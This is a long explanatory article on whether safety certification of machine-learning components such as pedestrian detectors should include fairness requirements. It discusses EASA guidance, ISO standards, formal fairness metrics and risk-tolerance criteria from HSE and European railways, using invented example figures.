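# Fairness requirements in the safety certification of machine-learning components

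## Certification, safety cases and what fairness means for a learned component

Fairness requirements in safety certification are conditions on how evenly a safety-critical product protects different groups of people. A machine-learning component is a part of a larger system whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer. Examples include the pedestrian detector in a car's braking system, software that finds the runway in a camera image during an automatic landing, and software that looks for tumours in mammograms. Some of their errors can injure people, and these errors may affect some groups, such as children, more often than others. Engineers, regulators and researchers disagree about whether developers should have to provide any evidence of how the errors are distributed across groups before the product enters service.

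Certification predates machine learning and has a settled meaning. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or seriously injure people, badly damage equipment or harm the environment.

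### How certification works

In civil aviation, engineers start by listing the aircraft's functions, asking how each could fail, and grading the consequences from no safety effect to catastrophic. The grade determines how rare the failure must be and how strict the development process must be. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, give an illustrative analysis for an aircraft that lands by camera. A wrong pitch angle would be catastrophic, so it may occur no more than once in a billion approaches. The learned component detects the runway, and they grade a failure to do so as "major", with a permitted rate of one in 10,000 approaches. The component does not operate the controls, and conventional subsystems monitor its output and keep it within bounds.

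Engineers derive each system's requirements from those of the aircraft, and each component's requirements from those of its system. In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) explain that a learned component's safety requirements state what is necessary to control its contribution to failures of the surrounding system. Every such requirement can be traced to a hazard at a higher level. A requirement that can't be has no obvious place in this scheme, and much of the dispute over fairness is about whether an unequal error rate counts as a hazard.

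Once the component is built, the developer has to show that it meets its requirements. Agogino and colleagues define assurance as justified confidence that people can rely on a product. They define evidence as the artifacts produced during development, such as test results and analyses, and statements of fact that others can verify.

In a safety case, the developer sets out step by step, with evidence for each step, why a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The top-level claim might be that an emergency braking system is acceptably safe on urban roads in daylight. Below that are claims about individual hazards, then requirements on components, and finally the test reports that support the whole argument. An assurance case has the same form but may concern any property, including security or fairness. Researchers at the University of York have published a method,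 AMLAS, for building the part of a safety case that deals with a learned component.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper on aviation, rail and road vehicles, describes how industries combine these elements differently. In rail, an independent assessor examines the system and its safety case before the authority considers approval. The applicant can argue that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in service, or analysing the risk explicitly.

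A new car model must conform to national and international rules as a whole vehicle, with no separate certification of its equipment. Manufacturers adopt further standards voluntarily. The main one, ISO 26262, deals with faults in electronics and software. A companion standard, ISO/PAS 21448 on the "safety of the intended functionality", deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when the camera and software work as built but the car still fails to recognise a pedestrian. Most errors of a learned component are of this kind. The standard includes a worked example of how to test automatic emergency braking. Engineers estimate from field data how likely a rear-end collision is without the system, require the hazardous event to be rarer than that, and calculate how many kilometres of driving data they need to show it.

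The permitted failure rate per approach and the collision probability are both single figures for a whole operation. Neither depends on who gets hurt.

### Why learned components strain the process

Conventional software is written and certified rule by rule. Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, developers must trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check that code and the results of those tests. They must also trace all code back to a requirement that justifies it.

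Durand and colleagues give three reasons why this fails for a learned model. A model often has millions of parameters, and different inputs activate different subsets of them, so nobody can follow the effect of a single parameter on the output. The parameters come from training data rather than from physics or the requirements, so any trace would have to pass through the data. Some models also build intermediate representations that people cannot interpret. Agogino and colleagues add that the difficulty is worst for functions such as perception, where the data take the place of detailed requirements. For example, nobody can completely specify what a child looks like to a camera, so a training set that contains no children in wheelchairs does not violate any specification.

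A second difficulty is statistical. ISO 26262 distinguishes random failures, which occur in hardware at a measurable rate, from systematic failures, which have a definite cause that a design change can remove. For software, it considers only systematic failures. But a learned model makes errors at some rate even when engineers have built it properly, and Delseny and colleagues conclude that the software standards in their current form do not apply to it.

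New standards have been slow to arrive. Tambon and colleagues found in 2021 that no certification method for machine-learning software existed. A joint aviation committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which dates from 2019, has been drafting a standard, ED-324/ARP6983. An August 2025 presentation gave June 2026 as the target for publication (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but the working group's page at EUROCAE lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is moving toward domain-specific requirements.

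Proposals for certifying learned components rely heavily on measured performance. Durand and colleagues would estimate a model's probability of failure over its operational design domain, the conditions in which it has to work, without examining the model's internals. The test set should mirror those conditions, with rare cases weighted by how likely they are in operation. Agogino and colleagues observe that the usual performance metrics give the average error on a data set, which is hard to relate to safety objectives. A model can also perform badly for a small group without changing the average much.

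### A braking system that meets its limit

Suppose a car's emergency braking system relies on a learned detector to recognise people in the road. The figures that follow are invented. The detector is tested on 10,000 adults and 1,000 children, and it misses 200 of the adults (2%) and 50 of the children (5%). The miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of real cases that a component fails to detect. For both groups together, it is 250 out of 11,000, or 2.27%.

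The safety requirement limits the overall miss rate to 2.5%, so the detector passes, but it would also pass with a much worse result for children. The limit allows 275 misses in all. Adults account for 200 of them, so the detector could miss 75 children, or 7.5%, and still comply. Better detection of adults would not necessarily help children. If the developer reduced the adult miss rate to 1%, the same limit would allow 175 missed children, or 17.5%.

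A missed detection does not always lead to a collision, because the driver may brake or a radar may detect what the camera missed. But the requirement on the component combines the two groups into one number, and nothing in the process so far would separate them again unless somebody chose to write the limit differently.

### The DEEL list and the place of fairness

The white paper by Delseny and colleagues helps show whether certification specialists would have noticed this. It was written by a working group in Toulouse, part of DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme on dependable and explainable learning. The group's members came from Airbus, Renault, Thales, the French railways and other organisations. The group judged the existing certification objectives insufficient for systems whose behaviour comes from data, and asked which properties such a system should have to be certified.

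Their answer was a list of "high-level properties". A high-level property, as they define it, is one that improves the chances of certifying a system when the machine-learning technique inside that system possesses it. The group considered the properties, taken together, necessary but not sufficient. There are eight:

- auditability: how far an independent party can examine the development and verification of the system;
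- data quality: how far the data are free of defects and have the desired features;
- explainability: how far people can understand the model's behaviour;
- maintainability: the ability to extend or improve a system while it still meets the requirements that have not changed;
- resilience: the ability to keep operating after an error or a fault;
- robustness: the ability to perform the intended function when inputs are abnormal or unknown, and to give equivalent responses to similar inputs;
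- specifiability: how far a list of requirements can describe the system correctly and completely;
- verifiability: the ability to evaluate an implementation and determine whether it meets its requirements.

Fairness is absent from the list, and how much that matters depends on how certifiers use the list. In what Delseny and colleagues call process-based certification, the developer follows a prescribed process and demonstrates the properties along the way. In property-based certification, the applicant demonstrates a fixed set of properties directly, and a property outside the set may go unexamined. The group recognized this general risk, noting that it is difficult to prove that a chosen set covers every certification objective.

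Fairness does come up later in the white paper, in a short passage on data representativeness. A model learns whatever correlations its training data contain. Some of these help because they also hold outside the training set. Others are accidents of collection, as in the standard example of a classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The group lists unrepresentative data, unbalanced samples and labelling errors among the causes of unwanted correlations. It points to methods that remove them from the data or add a constraint to training "which enforces the so-called fairness of the algorithm". The group writes that removing such correlations will increase accuracy in all cases.

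In that passage, fairness means freedom from misleading patterns and is valued because it makes the component more accurate. The passage doesn't mention groups of people. The same chapter describes a method that could have been used to consider them, stratified sampling, which divides a population into classes and samples each one. It gives gender, age group and nationality as examples but assigns them to "societal studies". The white paper's conclusion nevertheless lists fairness, with robustness and explainability, among the scientific challenges DEEL's researchers were working on, so its omission from the eight properties does not look like a rejection.

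Other lists from the safety side also omit fairness. Tambon and colleagues sorted 217 papers under six headings: robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, safe reinforcement learning and direct certification. Agogino and colleagues name robustness and generalisability (the capacity to perform as required on new inputs) as the key properties of a model, and ask for data that are representative, relevant, complete and accurate.

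Where fairness does appear, it usually comes from ethics. Delaborde (2022) showed a diagram of EASA's approach to trustworthy AI with one box for the safety assessment of machine-learning applications and another for an "ethics-based assessment". The diagram also includes "Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" beside such items as transparency and accountability. Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues, in *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment* (2024), reviewed the attributes that the French research programme Confiance.ai uses for critical systems. The six main attributes are data quality, dependability, operability, robustness, explainability and human control. Fairness is mentioned alongside politeness under respect for fundamental rights. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) repeats a survey's six dimensions of trustworthy AI, which put safety and robustness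 in one dimension and the avoidance of unfair bias toward groups or individuals in another.

*Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (2023) treats fairness as a property to certify, like explainability, robustness and safety. The definition of each property must specify how it will be verified, to guide the collection of evidence.

The most detailed of the later lists is in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026), by Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They took 163 quality attributes from three international standards and two earlier studies, merged the duplicates, and discarded those a developer can test only on the finished system. Fairness is one of the 30 that remained, so they think a developer can test it on the component alone. They also consider it a requirement that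 the surrounding system can place on the component. They define it as the capability to produce results "not biased towards certain populations", with race, gender and income as examples. They put it in a category named "Responsible AI", which also includes the consideration of health and safety risks.

Lewis and colleagues then surveyed 22 practitioners. When they asked which properties people test or should test, only two of the 128 answers were fairness, although about 6% were "bias", which they counted separately. Respondents gave fairness mixed ratings for importance, and the Responsible AI category received the most "not important" ratings. These results are weak evidence against fairness requirements because the sample was small and came from three kinds of organisation, and the same practitioners gave equally mixed ratings to health and safety risks, which no certifier would regard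 as optional. The researchers suggest that respondents may have thought the effort too great for the return, or may have assumed that somebody else deals with these matters when preparing the data.

### Data bias and unfair bias

That last assumption treats two kinds of bias as one. Data bias is a systematic difference between the data and the conditions of use. It need not involve people. For example, a runway detector has data bias if its developers collected images only in dry weather. Unfair bias is an unjustifiable systematic difference in how a component treats or protects people. An engineer can in principle establish data bias by measurement alone, but establishing unfair bias also requires judging whether the difference is justified.

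Data bias often causes unfair bias. If the developers of the braking system had filmed only near office buildings, their training footage would have included few children, and the detector would probably miss many of them. In that case, a safety engineer and an anti-discrimination lawyer would ask for the same repair.

The problem is harder when the data set has no faults. Delseny and colleagues call a sample representative if it contains the key characteristics of the population in similar proportion. Suppose there is one child for every ten adults both on the roads and in the training images. The data set is then representative with respect to age. But children are smaller in the image, and they count for only about one eleventh of the average error that training reduces. The detector can end up with a 5% miss rate for children even though the data match the road exactly. One remedy is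 to collect many more images of children than their share of road users, which makes the protection more equal but the training data less representative. A certifier who checks the data only for bias in the engineering sense would find no fault in the original detector and might object to the improved one.

### Definitions of fairness

To check a component for unfair bias, an engineer has to decide which quantities to compare. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) notes that there are many reasonable notions of fairness and mentions two families, group fairness and individual fairness. Group definitions compare rates, which can be stated exactly with some notation. Let Y be 1 if the thing the component looks for is there (a person in the road, a tumour in the scan) and 0 if it is not. Let Ŷ be 1 if the component reports it and 0 if it does not. Let A be the person's group, with a and b as two such groups.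 P( … | … ) means "the probability of the first, given the second".

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, holds when the component gives positive reports at the same rate in both groups, whatever the truth:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equal opportunity looks only at real cases and holds when the component detects the same share of them in each group. Equal detection rates are the same thing as equal miss rates:

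P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Equalised odds adds the same condition for false alarms, so that the groups have equal rates of both kinds of error:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Predictive parity turns the question round. It holds when a positive report is equally trustworthy in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

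Calibration applies to components that compute a score S between 0 and 1 before they say yes or no. Awadid and colleagues describe it as the match between predicted and true probabilities, and list it among the ordinary performance measures. As a fairness condition it must hold inside each group, so that among people with a score of 0.7, seventy in a hundred have the disease, whichever group they belong to:

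P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b) = s, for every score s

In a second invented example, a device reads scans from 1,000 older and 1,000 younger patients, of whom 200 older and 100 younger patients have the disease. In both groups the device flags 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, so it satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds. It flags 260 older patients (180 sick, 80 healthy) and 180 younger ones (90 sick, 90 healthy). Demographic parity fails because the device flags 26% of older patients and 18% of younger ones. Predictive parity also fails because a flag is correct 69% of the time for older patients and 50% of the time for younger ones. When a condition is more common in one group, some of these definitions conflict for any imperfect device, so these failures do not come from an engineering oversight.

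Equal opportunity is the fairness definition that fits the braking system's test results as they stand. The detector finds 98% of adults and 95% of children, a gap of three percentage points. Equalised odds and predictive parity cannot be applied without further assumptions, because the results contain no false alarms, and a false alarm on an empty road would belong to no age group anyway. In practice, a parity requirement would permit a stated gap between the groups, such as one percentage point, rather than demand exact equality. A per-group limit instead sets the same maximum miss rate for every group. With a limit of 2.5%, the detector would pass for adults and fail for children.

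Individual fairness does without groups. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) gives its core idea as similar predictions for similar individuals. In symbols, if d(x, x′) measures how much two people differ in the respects that matter for the task, and D measures how much the component's results M(x) and M(x′) differ, then

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′) for every pair x and x′

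This resembles local robustness, which Delseny and colleagues include in the DEEL list. Local robustness requires equivalent responses to similar inputs. For a classifier, this means that two inputs within a small distance of each other must receive the same label. The two ideas differ in how they measure distance. Engineers usually measure robustness using the distance between images, where a slight change in brightness is a small step. An adult and a child standing at the same spot in the same light produce quite different images, but they are alike in every respect that matters for braking. A detector can therefore meet the white paper's definition of robustness and still miss the child.

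People hold four views on what certifiers should do about such a detector. Some think certifiers should consider bias only where it makes the system less safe. Others think unequal protection is itself a safety defect, even in a system that meets its overall limit. A third group thinks fairness needs its own assurance case alongside the safety case. Sceptics think certifiers cannot, or should not, certify fairness.

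## The view that certifiers should consider bias only where it affects safety

On the narrowest of the four views, a certifier should consider bias only when it can contribute to an accident. If a component detects some people less reliably and someone may be injured as a result, the certifier should treat the bias like any other safety defect. Courts, equality bodies and employers should deal with bias that does other kinds of harm, such as giving one group of pilots worse rosters. EASA, which certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules, takes a position close to this one in Concept Paper Issue 2, its March 2024 guidance for developers of machine-learning systems.

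### Remit, expertise and dilution

A safety authority has only the powers that legislators gave it for a particular purpose. In introducing its AI ethics survey, *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, EASA writes, "Safety first, since safety is EASA's mission". If EASA refused to certify a system that it considered safe because the system was unfair, it would be using a safety power for another purpose, and the applicant could challenge the refusal. In the concept paper, EASA already applies this limit to some related topics. It tells developers that assessing whether a system could harm employment, society at large or democracy is outside its remit and belongs to other European or national authorities.

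The argument from expertise is that safety assessors are trained in failure analysis, which does not prepare them to judge whether a gap between two groups is justified. A finding of unfair bias depends on that judgement. Equality bodies and courts have procedures for hearing the people concerned and weighing the reasons for unequal treatment. A safety assessor who attempted this with a checklist might do damage, because the manufacturer could then present the certificate as proof that its product does not discriminate.

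Many certified functions also have nothing to do with groups of people. The concept paper's worked examples include guiding an aircraft to the runway by camera, taxiing automatically, predicting how fast aircraft climb and descend, and planning corrosion inspections. A corrosion model trained only on aircraft from dry climates could have a serious data bias. That bias would endanger everyone who flew in aircraft from other climates, and comparing men with women or old people with young people would not help to find it.

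Another argument is that a separate fairness goal would take effort away from safety, because assessors have limited hours and developers have limited budgets. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes proportionality as a cornerstone of its approach, meaning that the effort spent on assurance should match the safety risk and the degree to which people rely on the system. That principle gives no reason to spend effort on a goal unconnected to accidents. If a developer can afford to collect 10,000 more images, a safety goal would lead it to collect them in the conditions where errors are most dangerous, such as fog, while a separate fairness goal might lead it to collect images of a group whose error rate is above average but already very low. Applicants might also meet the new requirement with standard paragraphs that nobody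 reads, which would make their files harder to assess.

These arguments support the view to different extents. The argument from remit concerns who should act under present law, which legislators can change. The argument from functions that involve no people justifies a screening step, in which the developer of a runway detector, for example, could record that fairness does not apply. It does not justify limiting the duty for components that do involve people. The dilution argument is a plausible prediction about how assessors and developers would spend their time, but a trial could show it to be wrong. Fairness requirements would also add little work if developers already had to test by group for safety reasons.

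### How EASA divides bias between two parts of its guidance

In its first AI roadmap, EASA asked how to ensure transparency, non-discrimination and fairness in safety certification, according to the aviation news service AIN (2020). The concept paper contains the agency's most detailed answer. It is guidance, not law, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects until binding rules exist. It covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them.

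The ethical part builds on the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a questionnaire that an EU expert group published in 2020. The list has seven topics, which EASA calls "gears". In objective ET-01, EASA asks every applicant with a machine-learning system to carry out an ethics-based assessment, and it suggests using the gears to do so. Gear #5 is diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.

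EASA narrows Gear #5 in two ways. First, it interprets the topic as concerning individuals or groups of people, and assigns bias in data sets to learning assurance, the part of the guidance that governs how developers prepare data and then train and verify a model. Second, applicants check whether their system could have any impact on diversity, non-discrimination or fairness, and if it could not, they declare that the gear does not apply. If there is an impact, they need to consider the questions on the list only if it is relevant to safety.

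Under objective ET-04, the applicant should ensure that nobody creates or reinforces unfair bias in the data sets or trained models, so far as that bias "could have a negative impact on performance and safety". To comply, the applicant can adopt a policy, procedures, guidance or controls that raise the awareness of everyone involved in development. This is a weak test of a strong objective, because an assessor can confirm that staff attended a course on bias without learning anything about the component they built. The same document is much stricter about monitoring a system in service, where objective SA-03 calls for metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods.

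An annex explains which of EASA's objectives, if any, addresses each question on the EU list. The following answers show how far EASA applies the safety condition.

| Question in the EU list, shortened | EASA's answer for aviation |
|---|---|
| Did you consider the diversity of users in the data? | The guidance on representative data covers this, when the concept of operations includes those users. |
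| Did you test for specific target groups? | Robustness tests on adverse cases should cover them. |
| Did you consult affected communities about the definition of fairness? | EASA's definition follows EU non-discrimination guidelines, so it regards all these communities as considered. |
| Did you measure fairness? | An applicant who uses that definition needs no quantitative analysis or metrics. |
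| Did you identify people, other than users, whom the system could affect? | Applicants need not do this, because compliance with EU rules protects the general public. |
| Could the system affect some groups disproportionately? | The safety assessment should prevent this by design, and incident reports and monitoring should help to remove whatever remains. |
| Can people with disabilities use the interface? | There is no additional requirement, because users of aviation products have specific licences and skills. |

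One question originally covered ways to flag "issues related to bias, discrimination or poor performance". EASA moved "discrimination" to the end of the sentence to present it as a consequence of bias or poor performance. On this understanding, a developer who removes the engineering fault has also dealt with the discrimination.

### What representative data can and cannot fix

This view is often correct. Under learning assurance, developers have to show that their data are accurate and represent the conditions of use. They then check the trained model for bias, use explainability methods to look for bias that earlier checks missed, and monitor the system in operation. Representativeness covers the diversity of users whenever the concept of operations, which describes who will use the system and how, includes those users.

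Pilots and controllers, for example, speak English over the radio with many accents. If the concept of operations for a speech recognition system describes an airport with international traffic, a training set of native speakers does not represent the people who speak on its radio. The developer has to add the missing accents even without a fairness requirement. Tests on specific target groups would then show whether the model still recognises some speakers badly.

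The narrow view is also easier to defend in aviation because people on an aircraft share its risks. When the software misinterprets a pilot with an unfamiliar accent, the error endangers everyone on board and perhaps a second aircraft. More errors for a minority of speakers therefore raise the accident risk of the whole operation, and an ordinary safety assessment has a good chance of finding the problem. On a road, a pedestrian whom the detector misses is the person likely to be hit. The added risk stays with the group that the detector misses more often, and if that group is small, the overall accident risk hardly changes.

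Even in aviation, representative data do not guarantee equal performance. The hypothetical braking system missed 5% of children although its training images matched the road exactly, because only about one in eleven of the people in those images was a child. Speech recognition could likewise be less accurate for a rare accent, even if the accent appeared in the recordings exactly as often as on the radio. EASA distinguishes unfair bias from data bias, but answers most questions about unfair bias by referring to its objectives on data and model bias. If the data are sound and the model still performs worse for one group, the developer has to rely on the checks of the trained model and the tests on target groups. The annex sets no numerical limit on the difference between groups, and its answer on metrics suggests that EASA did not expect applicants to need one.

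The safety condition also excludes some possible harm to aviation workers. One scenario in EASA's ethics survey is a system that monitors pilots' physiological data. Failing to notice that older pilots were unwell would clearly affect safety. But if the system produced more false alarms for older pilots, it might make flying slightly safer while those pilots lost work. ET-04 would not obviously apply to the false alarms, and supporters of the narrow view would say that employment law should cover them.

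### Whether the 2025 proposal widened the duty

EASA is preparing binding rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. EASA says the draft responds to the EU AI Act's requirements and supports the safe use of AI in aviation, and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. The public had three months to comment (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, 2025).

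That month David Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, presented the planned ethics rules to other authorities. In *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, he described a duty to stop unfair bias from arising or growing, in data sets or trained models, "during the operations involving the AI-based system". The new wording omits the condition about performance and safety so, read literally, it would cover the false alarms for older pilots.

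Some other evidence suggests a wider duty. A second presentation by Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, set EASA's ethics objectives beside articles of the AI Act, including one that requires developers to examine data for biases that could affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Only the first of these effects concerns safety. In *Navigating the Runway*, the trade publisher Halldale quotes EASA as saying that the proposal has "a strong emphasis on managing bias, fairness, and ethical considerations", particularly where personal or sensitive data are involved.

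But slides often leave out conditions to save space, and Waller's second presentation marks several of the existing objectives to be kept as they are. In the conference paper of September 2026, which is later than both presentations, EASA places fairness and non-discrimination under "ethics and societal acceptance", to be considered "especially where AI may influence safety-related decisions" or use sensitive data. This is looser than the condition in ET-04, because "especially" allows for other cases. Yet the paper also suggests questions that authorities could put to applicants, under six headings from intended function to operational monitoring, and none of them concerns fairness. The closest is about how representative the data sets are. It is unconfirmed that the duty has widened, and the missing words on one slide are weak evidence that it has.

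The difference between a duty limited to safety and a general one may matter more in the next stage. EASA told Halldale that a second proposal would connect the general framework to existing aviation regulations. EASA's terms of reference for this work list the regulations concerned, including those on aircrew and their medical fitness and on the licensing of air traffic controllers. Software in those areas might assess people directly, so the difference would have practical effects. The September 2026 paper lists the first proposal among EASA's recent work but no second one.

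It also lists a draft of Concept Paper Issue 3, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026. According to EASA (2026), the draft extends the guidance to further techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and to operations in which no human user is present. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a regulation that amends both the AI Act and EASA's basic regulation, from which EASA derives its powers, according to EPRS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the Parliament's research service. An argument from EASA's remit therefore depends on legislation that can change.

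### What aviation professionals expect

EASA asked 231 aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI, including speech recognition in radio communication and software that assigns crews to flights. Their average acceptance rating was 4.4 out of 7, and about two thirds rejected at least one of the uses (EASA, 2025).

The respondents' reasons for refusing AI extended well beyond accidents. Of the 2,395 reasons Waller counts, about 30% concerned the AI system itself, 28% its negative effects on people, 11% the use of personal data and 6% the danger to aviation safety. The share concerned with safety is probably higher than 6%, since some worries about the system itself were presumably about unreliability, which is dangerous. An unfair roster would belong in the second largest category, negative effects on people.

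Respondents also wanted rules in areas with little connection to accidents. For crew assignment, 82.7% saw a need for regulation, compared with 87.9% for speech recognition. Support for oversight by EASA itself was lower, at 51.8% and 58.8% respectively. Waller reports that professionals expect somebody to identify, monitor and eventually eliminate bias, with no mention of whether it affects safety.

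The survey shows that the people who work with these systems would not regard a broader duty as a distraction, which counts somewhat against the dilution argument. It cannot show what EASA has the power to do. The sample also included no passengers and was far from representative of the people aviation affects. About 80% of respondents were men, most had more than ten years' experience, and roughly a fifth worked for national aviation authorities.

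### Bias in functional-safety standards

Standards for road vehicles also start from safety. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the full standard that replaced ISO/PAS 21448 in 2022, both define it as the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, extends this approach to errors in AI components that make the vehicle behave unsafely. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from the same year, gives guidance on AI in safety-related functions across industries. Like EASA's guidance, all four cover a biased detector because it can injure someone, but not biased music recommendations in the same car.

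The agreement is looser than it appears, for two reasons. First, EASA can leave the general public out of its fairness questions because its applicants build tools mostly for licensed professionals, whereas a carmaker's braking system must detect members of the general public. Second, ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a certain context according to "valid societal moral concepts". If a society considers it unacceptable to protect children less well than adults, an engineer could call the difference an unreasonable risk in the standard's own terms. The definition does not specify how large the difference would have to be.

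### When the average does not change

The main objection to the narrow view is that "affects safety" has no clear meaning when a bias leaves the average unchanged. The braking system's original detector misses 200 of 10,000 adults (2%) and 50 of 1,000 children (5%). An alternative that missed 226 adults (2.26%) and 24 children (2.4%) would also miss 250 people in total, so both would have the same overall miss rate and pass a limit of 2.5%. Yet the original detector is about twice as likely as the alternative to miss a child, and slightly less likely to miss an adult.

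Whether the bias in the original detector reduces safety depends on how safety is measured. The bias has no negative impact if safety means the total number of misses, but it has a large one on children if safety includes the risk to each group. ET-04 does not specify which measure an assessor should use, and a definition of safety does not settle the question either. *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, for example, defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, which leaves open whose risk counts and who decides what is acceptable.

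A supporter of the narrow view can accept the first reading, on which the two detectors are equally safe. Choosing between them then means deciding whether adults should bear slightly more risk so that children bear much less. On this view, legislators should make that decision because engineers have no mandate to do so. The position is consistent, but it has a serious drawback. The authority would also have to certify a detector that missed 7.5% of children, as long as the miss rate for adults kept the overall rate below the limit.

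The better reply is that a system has to be safe throughout its operational design domain, and an average over the domain does not establish that. If a landing system often failed to find the runway at night, the authority would restrict it to daylight, however well it performed by day. Children on a road are as foreseeable as darkness, so a much higher miss rate for them is a safety finding regardless of the overall rate. EASA's annex contains part of this reply, since it says the safety assessment should prevent disproportionate effects on groups.

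To use this reply, however, an authority has to say which groups count as separate conditions and what miss rate is too high for each. EASA's statement that applicants need no fairness metrics makes this harder, because nobody can find a disproportionate effect without measuring it. Anyone who gives this reply also concedes that a system can meet its overall limit and still be unsafe for some of the people it is supposed to protect. The narrow view then amounts to considering only injuries and deaths, and preferring limits on each group's miss rate to equal rates across groups. If the limit were 2.5% for each group, the original detector would fail because it misses too many children, and the alternative would pass. A third detector that missed 1% of adults and 2% of children would also pass, and on this view the certifier would have no reason to ask why the rate for children was double.

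## The view that unequal protection is itself a safety defect

Holders of the second view consider the distribution of risk part of safety. They argue that a system is not acceptably safe if it moves risk onto an identifiable group, even if it reduces deaths and injuries overall. A certifier who found such a shift would refuse or restrict the product on safety grounds, without deciding whether anyone had broken discrimination law. Holders of this view mostly ask that no group's risk rise, or that no group's risk exceed a limit. They do not require equal error rates.

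The idea is older than machine learning, and engineers who have worked on chemical plants, nuclear power or railways will recognise it.

### Equity and utility in risk regulation

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorts the tests that regulators apply into three "pure" criteria. An equity-based criterion assumes that every individual has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, the regulator sets a maximum risk for any individual and accepts nothing above it, whatever the benefits. A utility-based criterion compares the benefits of a safety measure, such as lives saved, with its cost in money. The regulator can tilt the comparison toward safety by requiring the measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefits. A technology-based criterion requires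 state-of-the-art controls in all circumstances.

HSE finds a fault in each type of rule. Equity-based rules can force decisions to be based on unrealistic worst cases, at excessive cost. Utility-based rules set no upper limit on the risk one person may face. Technology-based rules would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

HSE therefore combines the criteria. The equity criterion governs the top band, where risks are unacceptable. Risks in the middle band are tolerable if the operator keeps them as low as reasonably practicable (the ALARP principle), which is mainly a matter of utility. Risks in the bottom band are so small that HSE would not usually ask for further action to reduce them. HSE puts the upper boundary at an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them.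 The lower boundary is 1 in a million for both groups.

HSE calls these figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do far better and public concern usually arises before the limits are reached. One cause of concern is how the risk is distributed. HSE writes that a hazard with a low average risk may "impact unfairly on vulnerable groups, such as the young or the elderly", and gives domestic gas as an example. In the late 1990s gas killed about one person in 1,510,000 each year in Great Britain. This average was below the lower boundary and gave HSE no reason to act. But some landlords skipped the safety checks on their heating systems and put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk, so HSE responded with enforcement and publicity.

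HSE still presents *Reducing risks, protecting people* as the approach its inspectors use, on a page updated in July 2024. According to the risk consultants Burnup and Smith, industry widely uses the document to set the boundaries between the bands.

### Limits per person and limits in total

A limit on individual risk and a limit on total risk can give opposite answers. If person i has a probability rᵢ of dying from an activity in a given year, the expected number of deaths is the sum over everyone exposed:

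D = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

A total limit restricts D, and an individual limit restricts the largest rᵢ. If a chemical works exposes 100 neighbours to an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 each, the expected number of deaths is only 0.1 a year, but every neighbour's risk is ten times HSE's limit for the public. If a consumer product exposes 50 million people to an annual risk of 1 in 100,000 each, nobody's risk exceeds the individual limit, but the expected number of deaths is 500 a year. HSE therefore needs both kinds of limit. For a single major industrial site, it proposes to treat the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year.

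European railways have a rule of each kind. One of them, GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "at least as good overall"), requires an applicant to show that a new system is no worse in total than an existing reference system. The word *globalement* permits trade-offs, so a new signalling system could increase the danger to track workers if it reduced the danger to passengers by more.

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) caps the risk to each person. It starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children between about 5 and 15, and allows a new technical system to add only a small fraction to that rate. Bianco, Mariani and Schlatter (2016), in *A possible universal approach for risk assessments*, describe how the signalling department of the Swiss Federal Railways applies it. The limit for a passenger is one twentieth of the minimum mortality, or 1 in 100,000 a year.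 The limit for a train driver is 1 in 10,000, on the reasoning that drivers can do more to prevent an accident and commuters have less choice about the risk. If a hazard exceeds either limit, the railway must act regardless of cost. It considers total risk only after that, and looks for the measures that improve safety most for the money.

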